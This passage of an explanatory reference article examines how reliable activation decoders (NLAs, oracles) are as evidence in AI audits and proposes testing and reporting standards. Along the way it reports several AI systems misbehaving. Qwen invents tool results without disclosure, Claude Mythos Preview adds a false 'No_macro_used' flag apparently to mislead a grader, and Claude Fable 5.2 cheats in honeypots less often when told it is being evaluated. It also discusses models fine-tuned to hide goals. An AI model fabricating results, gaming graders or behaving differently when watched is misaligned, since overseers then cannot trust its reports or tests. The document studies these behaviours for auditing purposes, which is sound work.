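Karvonen and colleagues note that the test covers only causes that someone can remove by editing a prompt, and that nobody knows how many of the claims a perfect reader of activations could predict. The test also limits the tools to reading activations, because steering the model would come close to running the experiment itself. The results don't show whether the activations lack the causal connection or the tools fail to find it.

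An NLA could still be useful for suggesting explanations that researchers then test in other ways. To check how much an NLA adds to this, the CHIVE researchers gave two older Claude models descriptions of four of the behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated. They left out the causes and asked the models for their five best explanations. For each behaviour, the cause found with the NLA was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 first guessed faulty training data for the unexpected Russian replies in 9 of 10 attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess.

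### Why audits of fine-tuned models give better results

The same kinds of tool have helped researchers audit models that had been fine-tuned to hide something. For example, agents using an NLA traced the behaviour of a misaligned Claude Haiku 3.5 to its knowledge of reward-model biases. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered most of the secret words in their fine-tuned models from differences in activations. They didn't need the models to generate any text, because the most informative tokens came before the user's message.

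According to Karvonen and colleagues, the contrast arises because fine-tuning adds an unusual concept to the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt. An auditor can read the activations at the start of the assistant's turn and look for anything the conversation doesn't account for. But the cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually a feature of the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min". The decoder's output will include that feature alongside everything else in the prompt, with nothing to mark it as the cause.

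Finding a secret word is therefore weak evidence that a tool can explain ordinary behaviour. The secret-word tests more closely resemble an audit of a model suspected of having learned a hidden goal in training, although commercial training may leave a less obvious trace than narrow fine-tuning.

### Hints and fabricated results

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA can show why a model gave a wrong answer. They gave 31 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen chose that wrong option, they checked its answer without the square. The square had misled Qwen if it now answered correctly, and had made no difference if it gave the same wrong answer.

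The test set has 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. A judge reads the NLA's description of the activation at the last square and estimates the probability that the hint misled Qwen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar task, but theirs is about whether the squares mark correct answers, which is a fact about the text. In this test, the text has the same pattern in both groups, and the judge has to work out what Qwen would have done without the hint.

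Scores on this test rose during the first 100 steps of NLA training and then stopped improving. When the NLA was given activations from more layers and positions, most other scores improved but these didn't. Bazzani and Mossing, citing CHIVE, suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. Another possibility is that the activation at the square comes before Qwen's answer is determined.

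Methods that intervene can reveal more about how hints affect a model's answers. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of ethical disputes and suggested that the author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of one model, a version of Qwen3-8B trained by DeepSeek, from 72.3% to 62.5%. They found an explicit mention of the suggestion in only 113 of 500 responses.

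They then replaced activations at the question and at tokens such as line breaks and punctuation with activations from a prompt without the suggestion. This shifted the models' word choices towards what they would have written without the suggestion, which is direct evidence that the original activations carried part of its influence. An auditor who looked for that influence only at words like "guilty" or "unfair" could have missed it.

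Im and colleagues also trained a small network to edit activations to imitate the effect of adding or removing the suggestion. The network reproduced 47.8% of the effect on the DeepSeek model's output when it was trained to match the model's output probabilities, but only 20.4% when it was trained to match the activations. An NLA's training also rewards matching activations, so its descriptions may leave out small differences that have a large effect on behaviour.

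Bazzani and Mossing tested for something closer to a belief. They built 62 office tasks, such as looking up a licence number, that were impossible because a necessary tool didn't work. They kept the cases in which Qwen reliably invented a result without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that Qwen represented the data as fake. A judge rated each description from 0 to 10 for how clearly it indicated fabrication, and a rating of 7 or more counted as detection. Only about 1% of descriptions of honest transcripts scored that high.

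The low false-alarm rate shows that the NLA doesn't describe all data as fake. But invented data often looks invented, with numbers like 12345, and the verbalizer could be responding to that. Researchers could check for this by testing real results that look made up and invented results that look real. Scores also varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing don't use this test to compare versions of their NLA.

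### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

If an NLA could show the steps a model takes before it writes anything, auditors could monitor that reasoning as they now monitor written reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA could do this on 4,913 maths problems that Qwen had to answer immediately with a number. A judge checked whether any of five descriptions mentioned a method that could plausibly have led to the answer. Qwen may not have used that method, though, and the verbalizer could have inferred it from the type of problem.

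Hu and Greenblatt looked more closely at this possibility in an earlier, similar test. They gave about 900 school competition problems to three open models and used publicly released NLAs to describe the last activation before each answer. Gemma-3-27B answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems correctly. For those 45 answers, 76% of the descriptions contained hints of steps that could have led to the answer, but only 16% resembled a connected line of reasoning. For the 78 wrong answers, 14% of the descriptions contained such hints, and one resembled a connected line of reasoning.

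The NLA may have decoded Gemma's reasoning, which would be more coherent when the answer was right. Or it may have decoded the problem and the answer, then filled in steps to connect them, which is also easier when the answer is right. Several results kept Hu and Greenblatt from ruling out the second explanation. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation descriptions from the problem alone, and the best of ten imitations could be used to reconstruct the activation as well as the NLA's own description could. An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B often wrote out complete, correct solutions when it received activations from the problem text. It did so just as often when Qwen's answer was badly wrong, so the oracle was probably solving the problems itself.

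The reconstructions were also too coarse to confirm the details of a calculation. When the researchers changed only a price in one problem, the average activation over all versions was closer to each version's activation than any of the three NLAs' reconstructions were, so each NLA's FVE on these versions was below zero.

One case looked much more convincing. Gemma had to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but it wrote 561. The NLA's description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special class of composite numbers whose smallest member is 561. When the researchers removed this mistake from the description and steered Gemma with the difference, it answered 6.

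They then tried the same kind of edit on 65 problems that seemed likely to respond to steering. The vector from a problem's own description corrected Gemma's answer in 11 cases, and a vector from a randomly chosen other problem did so in 10. Both success rates are low and nearly equal, so the correction to 6 is weak evidence that the NLA had found the cause of Gemma's mistake.

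## What should be tested and reported before a reading counts as evidence?

How much evidence a reading needs depends on how someone uses it. If an auditor uses "The model has noticed a risk of bleeding" only to decide which conversations to read first, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. The same reading needs much stronger support if a developer cites it to show that a model is safe to release.

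### Published recommendations

Li and colleagues argue that a task can't support firm conclusions about a target model unless it controls for whether the answers come from that model's knowledge or the decoder's. They also use McNemar's test, which can help judge a decoder's small lead over a reader that has only the text. The test compares two methods on the same questions and counts only those where one is right and the other wrong. Suppose that, on 100 questions about medicines, the decoder alone is right on 12 and the text-only reader alone on 6. The decoder leads by 6 points, but 18 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 6 about 24% of the time.

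Dingeto asks for evidence about each claim, from the reversal test and an independent reconstructor, instead of a score for the whole description. Swapping the reconstructor can give reason for suspicion even when nobody knows the truth. In Dingeto's small models, the swap lowered the reconstruction score by 0.17 to 0.38 for NLAs trained in the standard way, which had private codes, and by about 0.003 for NLAs trained on RECAP models, which had none.

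Bauer and colleagues mostly give advice about scoring. They recommend AUC for yes/no questions and repeated sampling for open ones. When they compare an oracle with a text-only reader, they give the oracle at least 20 activations by default. They also trained every version of their oracle on the same amount of data and repeated runs with different random seeds where they could. Without those precautions, a better score might only reflect longer training or a lucky seed.

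For generalisation, Shirakawa and colleagues recommend varied training data, test categories absent from training, and separate checks on each component. In brain decoding, one such check is to give the picture generator the correct features and see whether it recovers the original picture. If it can't, better brain recordings won't help. Researchers could similarly give an NLA's reconstructor an accurate description written by a person. If the reconstruction is still poor, the verbalizer may not be at fault.

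*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) treats whatever a tool extracts from activations, including an NLA's text, as only a candidate finding until changing it shifts the model's behaviour in the predicted direction. Munigety tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Some sparse autoencoder features responded very strongly to a single name, and switching one off weakened the model's preference for that name. Yet the model still got 98% of the prompts right with fifteen of these features switched off at once. More selective features also tended to affect the answer less (r = −0.56). A very clear reading can therefore describe something the model hardly relies on.

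### Matching the tests to the claim

None of these papers proposes a complete standard. The table combines their advice with tests from earlier work. The pairing of claims with tests and the requirement to fill all four cells of the two-by-two test are this reference's own synthesis.

| Claim | Tests it needs | Recommendations it builds on |
|---|---|---|
| The text depends on the activation | The decoder beats its null models, including hard negatives, with the same number of attempts | Lek and colleagues on hard negatives, Bauer and colleagues on scoring |
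| It adds to the input | The decoder beats a capable model that reads the full text, or answers questions the text can't settle | Li and colleagues |
| The knowledge is the target's | In the two-by-two test, the score rises when the target learns a fact and stays at chance when only the decoder does | Li and colleagues |
| This particular sentence is true | Researchers have measured the decoder's precision for this kind of claim, and evidence from outside the decoder supports the sentence | Dingeto |
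| This state caused the behaviour | Removing or reversing the state in the original run changes the behaviour as predicted, and a random change of the same size doesn't | Munigety |

Most uses of a decoder don't need every row. Someone who wants to match activations to conversations needs only the first row. An audit for a hidden goal needs the third row, because the decoder could describe a goal that it learned in its own training and that the audited model doesn't have.

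The fourth row is the hardest to satisfy for claims about internal states, because nobody knows the right answers. Researchers can measure precision on models trained to have a known secret, but precision may be lower for states that ordinary training produces. Dingeto's reversal test can't replace outside evidence, because a false claim can still matter to the reconstruction.

The test in the fifth row removes the state from the original run because adding a state shows only that it *can* produce a behaviour. But if removing it doesn't change the behaviour, the model may hold the same information elsewhere, as GPT-2 apparently did with names. Results can also depend on the prompts. When Munigety reworded the sentences or used new names, the features often responded as before but had much less effect on the answer.

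### What to report

Readers can check a published reading against the table only if they know how the researchers obtained it. This list is also a synthesis. A report should give:

- the model the decoder started from and the data used to train it, including who wrote any warm-start descriptions;
- the layers and token positions it read, and whether the researchers chose them before seeing the results;
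- the number of samples, and how the researchers chose the examples they quote;
- the scores of the null models and of a text-only reader on the same cases;
- the decoder's precision for that kind of claim, and how common true cases were in the test;
- results on models or texts left out of training;
- readings that failed, including any that other evidence contradicted.

Precision is the share of the decoder's positive reports that are right. It depends on how common the state is:

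precision = t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p))

Here p is the share of cases where the state is present, t is how often the decoder reports the state in those cases, and f is how often it reports the state in the other cases. Suppose a decoder has t = 60% and f = 4%. If the state is present in half of the test cases, 94% of the decoder's reports are right. If the state is present in only 1% of the transcripts in a real audit, 13% of the same decoder's reports are right.

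The same problem affects the high precision that Bauer and colleagues reached by keeping only consistent answers, because every model in their test had a secret word. In a collection where most models have no secret word, any word the oracle named for those models would be an error.

Researchers should report similar details about their judges. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues marked 22 reports from their auditing agents by hand, adjusted the judge's instructions until it agreed with them, and then used the same instructions to grade every run. Fixing the instructions prevents later adjustments that favour one tool. But agreement on the 22 reports used for tuning will tend to overstate the judge's accuracy, so its error rate should be measured on new reports.

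### What these checks catch after publication

How researchers choose examples can make a decoder look convincing even when it has no information. Shirakawa and colleagues found a case of this in a method by Takagi and Nishimoto that turns brain activity into pictures. Takagi and Nishimoto generated five reconstructions for each test image and presented the one most similar to the true image.

Shirakawa and colleagues repeated the procedure after shuffling each voxel's values among the test images, which destroyed any link between the recordings and the pictures. The best of five generated pictures still looked convincing. If a picture generated without any information has a 10% chance of passing for a match, the best of five has a 41% chance. Selecting the best one also requires the true image, which a real user wouldn't have. BrainDiffuser, the other method in the comparison, later adopted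 the fairer procedure of generating five pictures and showing three chosen at random.

Selection was also a problem in a 2024 study by Koide-Majima and colleagues, who reported a major advance in reconstructing pictures that people had only imagined. Independent researchers reanalysed the study in 2025 and concluded that it had presented only the best-performing examples, at several levels of the analysis. They made four further criticisms:

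1. The similarity measures were circular, so they inflated the scores without showing that the pictures matched what people had imagined.
2. In a fair comparison with existing methods, the study's main innovations had no discernible advantage.
3. The central component, a "Bayesian" sampling step, did nothing. Its output was identical to that of standard optimisation.
4. Even a working version of that step would not have followed the principles of Bayesian statistics.

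These criticisms show that this study is weak evidence that imagined pictures can be decoded, not that decoding them is impossible. Readers could have seen most of the problems earlier if the study had reported its baseline scores, its results with the sampling step switched off, and how its examples were chosen.

NLAs carry similar risks. Scoring descriptions with the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer is partly circular, because the two may share a private code. An NLA's descriptions also vary between samples, so researchers can quote the most striking of many.

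### How developers use readings in audits

Anthropic's published audits show which kinds of corroboration a developer can get. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why the model sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one test, they asked it to use a code tool for a sum whose answer is 491, and rigged the tool to return 492. Opus answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

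The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later relied on that answer. A method that doesn't write text gave good support for this. The researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Opus read the question, and it influenced the final answer more than the feature for the tool's 92 did.

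The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Opus had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph supports the account of the arithmetic but doesn't test that conclusion about intent.

To investigate Opus's unexpected replies in Russian, the team changed "vodka" to "champagne" in the prompt. Opus still answered in Russian, so the word "vodka" wasn't responsible. The faulty training data they found later is stronger evidence because it explains the behaviour whether or not the NLA described the activations correctly.

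A reading from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview has less support. The model was told to complete a task without macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about a grader and treated the variable as a way to mislead the grader. The output alone shows that the model broke the rule and made a false statement. The researchers ran their follow-up, the experiment with odd and even numbers, on Opus 4.6, so it doesn't test what Mythos Preview represented when it wrote the variable.

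Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) places analyses of the model's internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment, so they bear on whether the model's behaviour in tests can be trusted. The card also describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If it is, readings of activations become more valuable but also harder to check, because written reasoning that a model can control is poor corroboration.

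*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic produced the evaluation awareness numbers in the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. Scores of 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak or that the awareness isn't connected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice.

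| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The passages that cheema quotes don't identify the tools, so the results may not be for NLAs. The scale also includes a causal claim, because a transcript scores 6 or more when a judge thinks awareness shaped what the model did. A judge who only reads the evidence can't establish that.

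### Applying the standard to "the model thinks this is a test"

For this reading, the public evidence satisfies the first row of the table, partly supports the next three and stops at the fifth.

The NLA's text depends on the activation. Its mentions of a test rose when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 towards the model's representation of being tested, and fell when they steered it away.

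It is less clear whether the reading adds anything to the input. The auditor already knows that the transcript comes from a test and wants to find out whether the model recognized this. The NLA found signs of awareness in evaluations where the model never expressed any in writing, so the reading added something to the model's output. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report how well a capable reader could predict, from the text alone, which transcripts the NLA would flag.

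The knowledge in a description could also come from the verbalizer instead of the target. Some descriptions name a benchmark such as GPQA, but a verbalizer that recovered a few words of a chemistry question might recognise the benchmark on its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that such inferences are less likely because the verbalizer sees only one activation. Researchers could settle the question by inventing a benchmark, teaching its style to the target, the verbalizer, both or neither, and checking in which of these four cases the descriptions mention it.

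The researchers checked their judge by hand only on whether a description mentions a test, not on whether what it says is true. The results may still reflect how artificial a prompt looks.

The fifth row requires evidence that suspicion changed what the model did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report steering results for how often the NLA and the model mention a test, not how often the model misbehaves. For Mythos 5.2, cheema argues that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes behaviour.

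The size matters because developers use these tests to predict behaviour in ordinary use. Let a be the share of test transcripts in which the model is aware, and m₁ and m₀ its rates of misbehaviour with and without awareness:

measured rate = a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₀

If an audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts and awareness of being evaluated has no effect, 2% is also the best estimate for ordinary use. If the model never misbehaves when aware, and is aware in 43% of transcripts, the rate without awareness is 2/0.57, or 3.5%. If it is actually aware in 90% of them, the rate is 20%. These calculations assume that the aware and unaware transcripts are otherwise alike, which they probably aren't, but they show that the estimate depends on both how common awareness is and how it affects behaviour. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be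 more common than the company believes.

Changing the prompt provides some evidence about the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result is also relevant to the Mythos 5.2 audit.

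This is an intervention with a large effect, but it covers one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative after a couple of days of research. It also shows what the model does when told about a test, not whether the model suspected one without the extra line or whether a decoder would have detected that suspicion. To test this, researchers could run the same honeypot without the line, subtract the vector for the state that the decoder reports, and count how often the model cheats. If it cheats more often, and subtracting a random vector of the same size doesn't have that effect, the suspicion had been reducing the cheating.

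### Would strict tests slow exploratory work?

Many useful readings would fail this standard when someone first sees them. Nobody had measured the NLA's precision for claims about users' native languages when it pointed to the cause of the Russian replies. The tests also take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and a two-by-two test would need at least a second decoder and a fine-tuned target. Even producing the descriptions is slow, because each takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million. Teams would probably stop reading descriptions if they had to pass every test first.

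A lead and a finding need different evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using NLAs to generate hypotheses and then checking these with other methods, which may take more resources. A lead only has to be worth checking, and even a small chance of being right can be enough. In one example, Munigety assumes that missing an error costs a company $50 and a false alarm costs $0.42. Under those assumptions, any alarm with more than about a 0.8% chance of being right is worth following up.

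Much of the testing also applies to the decoder as a whole rather than to each reading, so a team can measure null scores, text-only scores and precision once for a target model and reuse them until the model or the kind of text changes. Only the last two rows of the table require new work on a particular claim, and only if someone wants to rely on it. Small experiments can also be quick. All of Munigety's took about 20 minutes on an ordinary processor, though they used GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters.

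The reply is persuasive as long as people keep leads and findings separate, which is difficult in practice. A vivid description can influence an investigator before anyone has checked it, much as an NLA's descriptions misled Claude Opus 4.8 on some predictions in the CHIVE experiments. Teams can limit the problem by recording every lead they follow and how it turned out. If independent evidence confirms 10 of 40 leads, the team can estimate precision at roughly 25% with little extra work.

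The stakes also differ for alarming and reassuring readings. An unconfirmed sign of deception can justify more tests before a release, since a mistake would mainly cause a delay. An audit that finds nothing suspicious in the decoder's output is reassuring only if the developer knows how often the decoder misses real problems.
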